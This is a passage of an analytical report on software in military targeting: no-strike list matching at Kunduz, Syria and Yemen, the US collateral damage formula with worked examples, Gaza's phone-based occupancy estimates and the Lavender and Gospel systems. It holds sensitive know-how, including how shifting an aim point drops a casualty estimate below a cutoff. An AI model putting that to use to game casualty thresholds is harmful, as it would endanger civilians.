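Whether automatic matching would have prevented the attack depends on when the software ran. If planners had checked the target that the Afghans requested, with a buffer of 130 meters, the software would have correctly cleared it, because the hospital was 400 meters away. The crew mistakenly moved its aim to another building later, while in the air, so a check at the planning stage could not have caught the change.

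If the aircraft had stored a no-strike list and its fire-control system had compared every new aim point with it, the crew might have received an alert as soon as the system had an accurate position for the hospital. The list would have had to be recent, since MSF had sent the coordinates only four days before, and the crew had left without the usual data. A standard list that technicians updated every day and loaded before any emergency take-off would have met that need.

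The other opportunity was at Bagram. The aircraft's electronic link was down, so someone would have had to type the coordinates of its aim point into a program. The program could then have returned the match in a second or two, leaving most of a minute to call the crew back, which might have been enough. But the staff also believed that the ground force needed immediate protection, so an officer might have hesitated to stop the attack.

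Even a late alert could have saved lives, because the attack lasted about 29 minutes. MSF reached a US officer at Bagram by phone about 12 minutes after the shooting began. Campbell said the headquarters and the special operations commander took another 17 minutes to realize what had happened. CENTCOM attributes part of this delay to uncertainty about who was firing on the hospital. A program that had already matched the gunship's reported aim point to the hospital would have removed that uncertainty before MSF called.

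Kunduz is therefore a strong case for automatic matching, done either at the weapon or at the headquarters controlling it. But the conditions there were unusually favorable. The hospital's owner had supplied accurate coordinates, staff had recorded them within days, and the crew had reported the actual aim point, all of which a comparison needs.

### The UN notification system in Syria

In Syria, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, collected the coordinates of hospitals, schools and other sites from aid organizations that chose to take part. It passed the coordinates to Russia, Turkey and the US-led coalition so that their forces could avoid attacking those sites. The system was supposed to remove the excuse of not knowing, without changing the forces' legal duties.

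Many of these places came under attack during the Syrian and Russian offensive in the northwest in 2019. That December, *The New York Times* reported that Russian or Syrian attacks since April had damaged 27 of the 182 notified sites it had identified through five relief groups. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had by then set up a board of inquiry, which examined seven incidents involving notified or UN-supported places. In the April 2020 public summary of its report, the board found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out most of the attacks, but it did not name Russia. It recommended changes to the notification system.

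Software could reduce some of the problems. The *Times* found that relief groups had submitted some incorrect locations and that the UN had only recently created a unit to verify them. A program could plot each coordinate on current imagery as the organization submits it, ask the organization to confirm the building, and flag mismatches, such as a hospital plotted in an open field. These checks would catch many wrong locations, and would have made it harder for Russia to argue that the data was unreliable.

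It is less clear what happened to correct coordinates after OCHA sent them. They may never have reached the Syrian units that chose targets. If so, connecting the list directly to the planning tools would have helped, but only if the Syrian air force had wanted that connection. Aid workers had a worse suspicion, that the attackers used the coordinates to find hospitals. A program that measures the distance from an aircraft's target to the nearest hospital can also help a force that wants to hit hospitals.

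Automatic matching can prevent a strike only if the crew would stop on learning what the building is, as the crew at Kunduz would have. Russia withdrew from the notification arrangement in June 2020, which left its forces with no list to check, either manually or automatically.

### The Saudi-led coalition's lists in Yemen

The Saudi-led coalition that fought the Houthi movement in Yemen from 2015 also had no-strike lists, with information from the UN, aid organizations and the United States. It has not published the lists or the logs that would show who consulted them before a strike. Outsiders mostly have to rely on statements by the coalition's investigators and by the organizations whose buildings it hit, which often conflict.

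In August 2016 a coalition strike on an MSF-supported hospital in Abs killed 19 people. MSF said it had repeatedly given the hospital's coordinates to all sides. In June 2018 another strike in Abs hit a new cholera treatment center that MSF had not yet opened, and nobody died. MSF said it had notified the coalition of the site in writing 12 times. The coalition's investigators said MSF had not done enough to identify the site, and MSF rejected their findings.

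If MSF's account of the cholera center is right, the coalition had the coordinates and failed to get them into the list or to the people planning the strike. If the investigators are right, the center never properly entered the system. The remedy is similar in either case. A notification system could automatically send a receipt showing the building's outline on a map and its status on the list, so an organization would learn within a day if its emails had failed to get the building listed. For this kind of failure, automating the entry of protected places would help more than checking targets against the list faster.

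In October 2016, in the deadliest mistake the coalition has acknowledged, its aircraft bombed a funeral in a large public hall in Sanaa and killed about 140 people. The coalition's investigators said that officials on the Yemeni government's side had supplied false information that Houthi leaders were there, and that an air operations center in Yemen had ordered the strike without approval from the coalition's command. Preventing such a strike calls for more than a basic no-strike list, which might not have included the hall. In the US system, a civic hall would belong to Category II, outside the core set.

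Even a complete list would have been of little use if the people ordering the strike had skipped the procedure that called for checking it. Software can make skipping harder, for example by refusing to transmit a strike order until the comparison has run. That works only if every order has to pass through the software, and an operations center that could radio a pilot could still have bypassed it.

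## Estimating civilian casualties by computer

A target can pass the no-strike comparison and still have civilians living beside it. Suppose the warehouse with the nightly trucks stands next to an apartment block. Housing is in Category II, so a basic no-strike list may omit the block. Staff still have to estimate how many residents an attack would hurt.

The US military has a standard method for estimating civilian casualties, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in the same 2015 instruction as the no-strike rules. Most of the method is measuring distances and multiplying numbers, which is easy to program, but finding out who is in the buildings is much harder.

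The Joint Chiefs reduce the method to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected places or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or the same weapon used differently, avoid affecting them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause? And would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, or does a higher commander need to decide?

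### Levels 1 to 4: choosing a weapon

Analysts answer these questions by working through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a zone around the target and look for civilian buildings and gathering places inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low", the analysis stops, and the force may attack under that level's restrictions. Otherwise they move to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually make the zone smaller. Tighter restrictions also make the attack harder to carry out, so analysts start with the loosest.

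The size of the zone depends on the collateral effects radius, which is roughly the distance at which the danger to bystanders falls below a fixed threshold, with an allowance for the weapon missing and for errors in the target's coordinates. If 90 percent of bombs land within 8 meters of the aim point, and the recorded coordinates are within 6 meters of the target's true position 90 percent of the time, the allowance is √(8² + 6²), or 10 meters.

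At Levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of a serious wound to someone standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform. People just outside the line are still at some risk, so "low" does not rule out injuries.

Level 1 uses a single radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. Analysts identify the civilian objects inside it and look for hazards such as chemical plants, whose fumes could spread beyond the blast. At Level 2, they assume a guided weapon but not a particular warhead. At Level 3, they choose the warhead and can add a delayed fuze, so that the bomb bursts underground or inside the target, where the earth or walls absorb its fragments. At Level 4, they also consider how nearby buildings are constructed. They assume civilians are indoors, where a collapsing building is the main danger, so the threshold changes to 1 percent structural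 damage.

The real radii are in password-protected tables, but suppose that for the warehouse they are 400 meters at Level 1, 250 at Level 2, 90 at Level 3 and 40 at Level 4. An apartment block 50 meters from the aim point is inside the first three zones but outside the fourth. The estimate is therefore "low" at Level 4, and the force may attack with the chosen warhead and a delayed fuze, although nobody has worked out how many people live in the block. A street market at the same distance would require a Level 5 analysis, because its customers would be outdoors within the Level 3 radius.

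### Level 5: the casualty formula

Level 5 is the only level that produces a number of casualties, and the only one at which the final estimate can be "high". For each building or gathering place in the zone, analysts calculate:

Casualty estimate = (affected square footage ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors times the fraction of the building within the radius, which analysts round to a multiple of 5 percent. They take the population density, in people per 1,000 square feet, from a table for the country or region, which has separate columns for day, night and occasional events such as religious holidays.

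The casualty factor can only be 1.0 or 0.25. If the bomb has a delayed fuze and the people are indoors, the factor is 1.0 when any part of their building is within half the radius, and 0.25 when the building reaches only into the outer half. The factor is also 1.0 for people in an outdoor gathering place within the Level 3 radius.

Now suppose the near end of the apartment block is only 15 meters from the aim point. The block is 160 feet long, 50 feet wide and four stories high, so it has 32,000 square feet of floor space, about half of it within the 40-meter radius. If the table gives a night density of 2.5 people per 1,000 square feet, there are 40 people in the affected half. The near end is within 20 meters, so the factor is 1.0 and the estimate is 40 casualties. If the daytime density is 1.0, the estimate falls to 16.

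Analysts then add up the figures for all affected buildings, any known human shields, and any expected casualties from fumes or flooding, and round the total up to a whole number. They compare the total with a cutoff in the rules of engagement. If the cutoff is 20, the warehouse gets a "low" estimate at Level 5 with the restriction "Day attack only".

Because the casualty factor has only two values, a small change in the aim point can change the estimate a lot. If planners move that point six meters farther from the block, the near end is 21 meters away, just beyond half the radius. The factor falls to 0.25 and the affected fraction to 40 percent, so the night estimate drops from 40 to 8, though the real danger surely would not fall by four-fifths over that distance.

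Moving the aim point is a legitimate way to protect people, and the Joint Chiefs recommend considering it before Level 5. But a program that tries hundreds of aim points and chooses the one with the lowest casualty estimate will tend to choose points just past the line, where the estimate is most likely to be too low.

The density tables are another source of error. The public copy of the instruction contains only a blank table, with rows for more than two dozen kinds of place, including apartment buildings, museums, warehouses and stadiums. Each regional command is responsible for its own tables and sets priorities for them with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center. The Joint Chiefs base the densities on the standard maximum number of people for each activity, which should make the estimates cautious in ordinary times.

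But war changes how people use buildings. The night figure for a school presumably assumes that it is almost empty, but displaced families may be sleeping in the classrooms. If analysts can't establish how many people use a tent, the Joint Chiefs prescribe the density of a poor rural house, which could be far too low for a crowded camp. Staff can replace the table's figure with current observations, for example from a drone crew that has watched people come and go, but the new estimate is valid only while they keep the observations up to date.

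### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs warn that nobody should present a Level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. The method assumes the weapon works as designed, and it leaves out pedestrians, drivers and anyone else whose presence analysts can't predict with reasonable certainty.

It also leaves out secondary explosions. If the warehouse does hold rocket motors, they could explode and injure people in the far half of the apartment block, whom the estimate of 40 does not include.

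The Joint Chiefs do not require the method for many weapons that fire directly at a target, including the 40-millimeter and 105-millimeter guns on AC-130 gunships. The instruction dates from two months after an AC-130 attacked the hospital in Kunduz, but under its rules a crew in the same position would not have needed a collateral damage estimate before firing.

The method also assumes that the target has been correctly identified. Analysts must confirm that someone has positively identified the target, and stop if nobody has, but they are not responsible for making the identification. The Joint Chiefs reworded the first of the five questions in 2015 to make this clearer. In a footnote to that question, they report feedback from operations that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". Lewis and Ilachinski's analysis of Afghanistan put the share at about half.

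A mistaken identification also removes people from the count. The formula covers the area around a military target, but it covers the target itself only if analysts know it has a civilian use or civilian staff. In that case, they count everyone in the affected part as a civilian unless intelligence supports a different figure. Suppose the warehouse is a flour business with 25 night workers, but the file describes it as a depot run by soldiers. The estimate for the apartment block might be accurate, but the worksheet would omit the 25 people in the warehouse.

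### The steps that software already does

The Joint Chiefs of Staff designed the method to work with or without software. The 2009 edition of their instruction lists two authorized programs, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. The 2015 edition provides for tools that display or calculate the radii and tools that estimate how much walls and neighboring buildings would shield people. A technical group must accredit the shielding tools, because ordinary line-of-sight software may not reproduce the effects of a weapon and its fuze.

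Software can eliminate some errors that an analyst might make by hand, such as counting three floors instead of four and getting 30 casualties instead of 40, or taking the radius from the wrong row of a table. A program could also use the exact fraction of the building within the radius, although rounding to the nearest 5 percent changes the estimate for the apartment block by at most two people.

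Speed matters more in dynamic targeting. When there is no time for a formal estimate, a forward observer, an aircrew or a controller who directs air strikes can make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs consider this a degraded, riskier version of the method and usually don't allow Level 4 analysis in it. A program that already had the radii and a current map could improve on this by completing the full calculation in seconds.

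Other steps require someone to interpret images, for example to decide whether a shack is habitable, what a wall is made of or whether a canal is dry. The Joint Chiefs describe classifying nearby buildings as "time consuming and intelligence intensive". Image-recognition software could do some of that work and might also spot a new row of tents. But it can't count people asleep under a roof, so a program that estimates casualties must get the number of occupants from another source.

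### Estimates from mobile phones in Gaza

The Israeli military reportedly used mobile phones as a source for estimating civilian casualties during the war in Gaza. *The New York Times* described the practice in December 2024 and, according to Daily Sabah, called it a "crude statistical model". *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, explains the steps involved.

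The military's maps split Gaza into 620 sectors, each covering several city blocks. Software estimated how many phones were active in each sector from the signals that cell towers picked up. By comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels, the military estimated what share of the residents remained. Intelligence officers then assumed that the people in any particular building had left at the same rate as the rest of the neighborhood:

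Estimated occupants = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents still present

If a building had ten residents before the war and half the neighborhood had left, the officers assumed that five people were inside. According to Just Security, they typically did not put the building under surveillance to check.

The method had some advantages over using pre-war figures alone, which would have been far too high for any neighborhood that emptied after Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza on October 13, 2023. Phone data was available immediately and covered the whole territory. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites press reports that the military was tracking more than a million phones, close to the total number of active subscriptions before the war.

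But a phone that disappears from the network may still be in the building with its owner. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, the only power station had stopped working, and attacks had damaged the phone network. If half the residents of a sector stay and half of their phones are dead, only a quarter of the pre-war phones are active, and the estimate of how many people remain is half the true number. The military may have corrected for outages, but it has not explained how.

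The pre-war figures may also have been old. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data covering the same number of areas, 620, in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The data included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, and records of civilian movements and past attacks. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for. If the military based its casualty estimates on it, the starting numbers left out a large share of Gaza's children, because more than a quarter of the population had been born in the past decade, as Just Security points out.

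Just Security also notes that young children, old people and people with disabilities may not carry phones. This alone does not distort the estimate if families leave together, because the military compared phone use with an earlier level instead of counting one person per phone. But if people without phones are more likely to stay behind, as seems likely for the old and the sick, the method underestimates how many people remain.

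A neighborhood's average can also mislead when applied to a single building. If half the families leave and half stay, a house that was home to a family of ten contains either ten people or nobody, so an estimate of five is wrong in both cases. The errors could cancel out over hundreds of houses, but a commander has to judge each attack separately.

The errors would not cancel out if the military timed its attacks by who was at home. Fortune (2024), summarizing an investigation by *+972 Magazine*, reports that the military tended to bomb its targets in their homes, using automated systems to determine when they had arrived. A man who still sleeps at home is more likely than his neighbors to have a family that stayed. The neighborhood average would then be too low for the houses that the military bombed. The *+972* article, which the AI Incident Database has archived, reports that software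 miscounted the noncombatants in each household, though that software may not have been the phone model.

In a January 2025 response to the *Times*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) did not deny using evacuation rates. The IDF (2025) called the picture "partial and flawed" and said its methods of assessing harm had "high accuracy rates", but gave no figures. It also said it used other precautions where feasible, such as watching a building or timing the strike to avoid civilians. In an earlier reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF said it assessed every target individually by a variety of methods.

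The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The IDF acknowledged that some of the other measures had not been feasible in certain phases of the war, but denied that this broke the law. An individual assessment can also consist of applying the same neighborhood percentage to each building in turn.

### Displaced families in the apartment block

The apartment block shows how much the number of occupants matters. Suppose fighting has reached the city. The density table still gives 40 people at night in the affected half of the block, but only a quarter of the district's phones are active, so analysts reduce the estimate to 10. Because displaced families have moved in with relatives, 120 people are actually sleeping there. This invented example combines the US formula with an Israeli-style count of occupants.

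| Source of the number of occupants | People in the affected half | Casualty estimate, factor 1.0 | Casualty estimate, factor 0.25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Density table | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Phone model | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Actual occupants | 120 | 120 | 30 |

With a cutoff of 20 and a factor of 1.0, the phone model turns a "high" night estimate into a "low" one. The command could then approve a night attack itself, although the true number would have required a decision by the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it. With a factor of 0.25, even the density table gives a "low" estimate, and only the true number exceeds the cutoff.

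The arithmetic is correct in every row. A second program that checked the calculation would confirm the estimate of 10, because it would start from the same number of occupants. Better software would help only if it used new information, such as a count of people entering the building in the evening or an aid organization's list of shelters.

One improvement would be to let phone data raise an estimate but not lower it. An active phone is fairly good evidence that somebody is in the area, while a missing signal has several explanations. Analysts would then need to observe the building itself before using a figure below the one in the density table. The military drawback is that more targets would stay above the cutoff in districts that really had emptied, and drones would have to spend time watching them. But the remaining errors would be more likely to make a commander wait than to leave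 people out of the estimate.

### How estimates have compared with outcomes

A force can test its estimates by recording each one before the strike and counting the casualties afterward, including after strikes where it expected none. According to Just Security, the IDF rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed an attack, so its officers could not assess the accuracy of the phone model. It is therefore hard to know what the IDF's "high accuracy rates" could refer to. Senior officials kept using the model despite warnings from American counterparts and from within the Israeli military.

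The IDF argues that what matters, militarily and legally, is what a commander expected before the strike, not what happened. That is a reasonable standard for judging the commander, but correcting the next estimate still requires the results of past strikes.

Statistical methods can work very well in war. According to Just Security, Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used serial numbers from captured and damaged German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports had estimated 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But the mathematicians were estimating one total for a whole country, while the Israeli officers needed the number of people in a particular house on a particular night. Just Security suggests keeping the statistical model for its speed, checking its estimates against surveillance before a strike, and refining it with casualty counts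 afterward.

The best-known public evidence about US strikes comes from *The Civilian Casualty Files* (Khan, 2021), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties. The *Times* analyzed the assessments together to look for patterns, which officials admitted the military had not done, and reporters visited more than 100 of the sites. GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* reports that the team examined more than 1,300 alleged incidents from the war against the Islamic State. The *Times* concluded that the air war had suffered from deeply flawed intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting, and that thousands of civilians had died.

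These files do not provide an error rate for casualty estimates because they cover only strikes that led to an allegation. They leave out strikes that harmed nobody and strikes where nobody reported the dead. Aaj News' *Pentagon documents reveal ‘deeply flawed’ US air war in Middle East* reports more than 50,000 US air strikes over five years, but that figure includes Afghanistan, so using it as the denominator would be misleading. The files are more useful for showing how the process failed. The military had elaborate procedures for estimating civilian deaths, but the intelligence behind them could still be wrong.

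The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page on the series describes one case from July 2016, in which US special operations forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas in Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses. If a force believes that a house is a staging area, it will leave the people inside out of the casualty estimate and may then count their bodies as fighters, in which case comparing the estimate with the force's own report would show no error.

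A useful test therefore needs investigators who can find out who the dead were and a random sample that includes strikes with "low" estimates. A few hundred of these strikes could be enough. If investigators examined 300 of them, chosen at random, and found no civilian casualties, the command could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of its "low" strikes harmed civilians.

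## Cross-referencing intelligence in Israeli targeting systems

When staff check the no-strike list and estimate casualties, they assume that the warehouse holds rocket motors. They need corroboration to test that assumption, and software can look for it much faster than an analyst can. The software links records from several sources, which militaries call cross-referencing.

Most of the public evidence about how automated cross-checking works in war comes from Gaza, where the Israeli military has used a tool called Lavender for people and another called the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) for buildings. The military describes both as aids that help analysts compare intelligence. Officers who worked with them have described something closer to a production line for targets. The accounts differ partly because the same database operation can check a target or propose one.

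### How one operation can check or nominate

Intelligence agencies keep separate sets of records, such as intercepted calls, informants' reports, captured documents and phone locations. To cross-reference them, software links records from different sets that share a phone number, name, address or other detail, an operation database engineers call a join. The result may be a profile of one person, a list of everyone who meets some condition, or a score, if the software also weighs the linked records.

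Suppose an informant reports that Sami belongs to an armed group. An analyst searches for Sami's phone number and finds it in a captured list of the group's members. This is a check because the analyst started with a claim about one man and the search could have failed to support it.

Suppose instead that nobody has reported Sami. An analyst searches for every resident whose phone use resembles that of known members, and the software returns Sami's name along with thousands of others. His records fit together just as well as before, but only because the analyst searched for people whose records fit. The match is a nomination that somebody still has to check.

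The difference is large when the population is large. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel estimated about 30,000 people there belonged to Hamas. Suppose a pattern of phone use fits 80 percent of members and 1 percent of everyone else (both percentages are invented). If the informant is right half the time, finding the pattern in Sami's records raises the chance that he is a member from 50 percent to almost 99, provided the informant's mistakes are unrelated to phone use. But if an analyst searches the whole population for the pattern, the list will contain 24,000 members and 22,700 other people. If the analyst knows only that Sami is on that list, the chance that he is a member is about 51 percent.

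### The Israeli military's account

In April 2024 The Guardian published the military's answers to questions about Lavender as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

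The IDF (2024) published a longer statement on its data technologies in June and last updated it in October 2026. According to the current version, Lavender organizes and connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. The Gospel combines data from separate datasets and suggests objects, such as buildings, that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. An analyst must then investigate the suggestion, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander decides whether to strike.

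By this description, the Gospel nominates targets and a check follows. The military was blunter in November 2023, when its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that the military once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-assisted "machine" generated 100 a day in the 2021 fighting.

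As the IDF describes its rules, an analyst who "independently" reviews a suggestion from the Gospel considers the sources behind it, plus additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". The analyst must make their own judgment but may base it on the same evidence the system used. Rereading an intercepted call might show that the software misunderstood it, but it wouldn't reveal that the phone had changed hands the week before.

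NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes another statement, in which the military described the goal as "a complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a person's identification. Frequent matches would be good evidence that the software is reliable if analysts reached their conclusions before seeing the recommendation, but analysts who see it first may simply be accepting it.

### What officers told reporters

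Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war described Lavender very differently in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), also a joint investigation with Local Call. They said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Developers gave it information on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for people with similar characteristics. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. His examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

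Human Rights Watch examined a February 2023 presentation by the unit's head of AI, and believes the tool it described was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used "positive unlabeled learning", in which developers label the people they already believe to be militants and leave everyone else unlabeled. The unlabeled group therefore contains both civilians and undiscovered militants, and the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from. If it gives an unlabeled man a high score, he may be a militant or a civilian with similar habits, and the developers can only find out which by investigating him some other way.

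### Whether Lavender predicts who is a militant

The accounts conflict most directly over the ratings. The military said in April 2024 that it used no AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist, while +972's sources described a tool that made such predictions.

A 2025 investigation by the Associated Press (AP) supports the officers' account. In the Irish Examiner's reprint, *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, an intelligence officer who had used the systems said Lavender ranked people from 0 to 100. The ranking drew on intercepted calls and on family ties, such as having a father who was a known militant and had been in prison. This is probably corroboration, but most of the AP's military sources were anonymous, as were +972's, so readers can't rule out that the same officer spoke to both.

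The head of AI's presentation is stronger evidence because it came from a serving commander describing his own unit's work. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in footage +972 obtained, adding that people made the decisions in the end. He was describing a tool the unit had used in the 2021 fighting. His account is hard to reconcile with the April denial, unless the military had since stopped using the tool or doesn't regard a ranking as a prediction.

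The June statement, as it now stands, contains no such denial. In it the IDF rejects the narrower claims that the tools select targets autonomously or can be the sole basis for a target. A system that rates everyone in Gaza and passes the highest scores to an analyst would be consistent with both points. IEMed (2025), in a yearbook article on Israeli military AI, describes Lavender and the Gospel as tools for combining intelligence to create target profiles, which fits either account. An inspector with database access could settle the question quickly by looking for a field that stores a likelihood score. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without full access.

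### The 37,000 people

According to +972's sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The military denied that such a "kill list" existed. A list could name suspects without confirming that they were operatives, so the dispute is over what officers did with the names.

A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said the number of people Lavender flagged peaked at 37,000 and changed "all the time" with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the software began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. B. also said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, the software was learning to recognize government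 employees as well as fighters.

The 37,000 figure is not a count of people attacked. The military said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, but that total includes all kinds of targets. To learn how many people Israel attacked because of Lavender, an investigator would need dated copies of the list, the threshold used each day, and the strike records.

### The 10 percent error rate

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. +972's sources said the software was right about 90 percent of them, and that the army then approved its widespread use. The military has not published an error rate of its own. It told the AP that its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy" (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, a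 shorter version of the AP investigation).

Checking a random sample was sensible, and a few hundred cases are enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the true rate was probably between 7 and 14 percent. An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked.

The actual number of mistakes could easily have been higher, because the error rate from the sample applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew it. When officers lowered the threshold, they added people who resembled known militants less closely, so mistakes were probably more common among the additions.

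The error rate also depends on what the staff counted as correct. +972 describes the sample as a test of whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but B. took the remaining 10 percent to be people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated without being a fighter. If staff counted any affiliation as correct, more than 10 percent of the sample may have been non-fighters.

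The evidence the reviewers used is also not public. If they relied on the same intercepts as the software, they could have confirmed a man as a militant because of calls someone else had made on his phone. A better test would be to check a new random sample against evidence that Lavender had not used, applying a published definition of a militant.

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* draws on one of the army's records of the people it killed. The 83 percent is not Lavender's error rate, because it includes people who died near a correctly identified militant. It would be more useful to compare the names Lavender marked with the names of dead militants whom the army had identified from other evidence. Troops' field reports would be a poor standard for this. One battalion in Rafah recorded all of the about 100 Palestinians it killed as terrorists,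 but an officer in the battalion testified that all except two had been unarmed.

### The 20-second check

The military's rules require a person to examine every suggestion. An intelligence official confirmed to the *Washington Post*, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off on recommendations from these systems. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each alleged junior militant, mainly to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. He did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had flagged the person.

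A 20-second check could satisfy a rule that someone must approve each target, but it is inconsistent with the IDF's claim that an analyst thoroughly investigates each suggestion. According to +972, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without such an investigation. If so, either commanders made an exception that the IDF's general description leaves out, or officers broke the rules with their superiors' consent.

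The timing is also uncertain. +972 dates the approval to about two weeks into the war, but one of its sources, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another source said the army expanded its tracking list to tens of thousands of people a few weeks later. If E. is right, officers relied on unchecked lists for a much shorter time than the other testimony suggests.

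The voice check did at least use new evidence, and could reveal, for example, that a militant had given his phone to his wife. But B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and the voice check would miss all of those.

There is less detail about the Gospel. A source from the military's target-production center, which employs hundreds of people, told +972 that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said someone looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer, told the AP that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to approve one strike, and that the military was now approving hundreds a week.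 These figures don't show how long each approval took, because the number of staff could also have grown.

System logs could largely settle whether analysts were checking the system's suggestions. They might show how long an analyst kept a file open, whether the analyst played the original recording, and how often analysts rejected a suggestion, which would be the most useful measure. Rejecting one in five would mean the human check had some effect, but if analysts rejected almost none, an auditor would need to review a sample to see whether the suggestions were good enough to explain it.

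*Expedient or Reckless* (Elliott, 2024) also tried to reconcile the military's account with the press reports. David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advised caution in The National (2024) because the military had given nobody independent access. He argued that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. +972's sources partly support him, since they describe commanders who shouted for more targets and allowed high civilian casualties. But those commanders could not have worked through so many names without the software.

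Critics were still making this argument in late 2026. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concludes Lavender violates the law of war. Both criticisms could hold even if a person signed every approval.

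### Many records from one source

Even an analyst who takes an hour over a file can overestimate how much support it contains. Suppose Sami bought his phone from a cousin who belonged to the armed group, and kept the number. His profile might look like this:

| Entry in Sami's profile | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Calls to two known members | Intercepts of the phone before the sale |
| Membership of a militant WhatsApp group | The phone number |
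| Visits to a weapons store | The phone's location before the sale |
| "Probable member" in another agency's database | An analyst's reading of the same calls |
| High likelihood score | The four entries above |

Every entry in this case depends on the assumption that the phone was always Sami's. If that is wrong, none of the entries support the case, even though they come from two agencies and several kinds of intelligence. +972's sources said Lavender marked people who were using a device that had once belonged to a Hamas operative, as well as residents who happened to share a name and nickname with one. The second error happens when software links records by name alone.

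A single informant can produce the same effect. If he tells two agencies that the warehouse holds rocket motors, each files a report, and other analysts quote both reports in their own assessments. A search may then return five documents that all trace back to him, and he may have a personal motive for the claim, such as a debt to the flour merchant.

An old classification can spread in a similar way. The AP's source said that a father's record as a militant counts toward his son's rating. If an analyst wrongly listed the father as a militant ten years ago, that mistake raises the son's rating today, and a high rating for the son could in turn raise his friends' ratings. The IDF says its tools use sources that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized", and that they do not generate new intelligence. It offers this as reassurance, and it does mean that a person has looked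 at the material at some point, but any mistakes that person made carry over into the tools' results.

One misread document can affect many people at once. An Israeli officer told the AP that the system had misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants. If each student's profile linked to that list, every link would repeat the same mistake, even if it looked like separate evidence against each student.

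Translation is another source of error that cross-checked records can share. According to Mednick and colleagues, the Israeli military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. It can then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems, and vice versa. If the software mistranslates a sentence, the same mistake may appear in the transcript, a keyword search and a person's profile, so all three will agree. The military says an Arabic speaker has to check translations, but listening to the original recording takes an extra step. One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes that came from incorrect machine translations.

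Links between buildings and Hamas may be too easy to find. A former intelligence official told +972 that "Hamas is everywhere in Gaza" and that anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could do so. If a search can connect almost any building to Hamas, a connection is weak evidence about a particular building.

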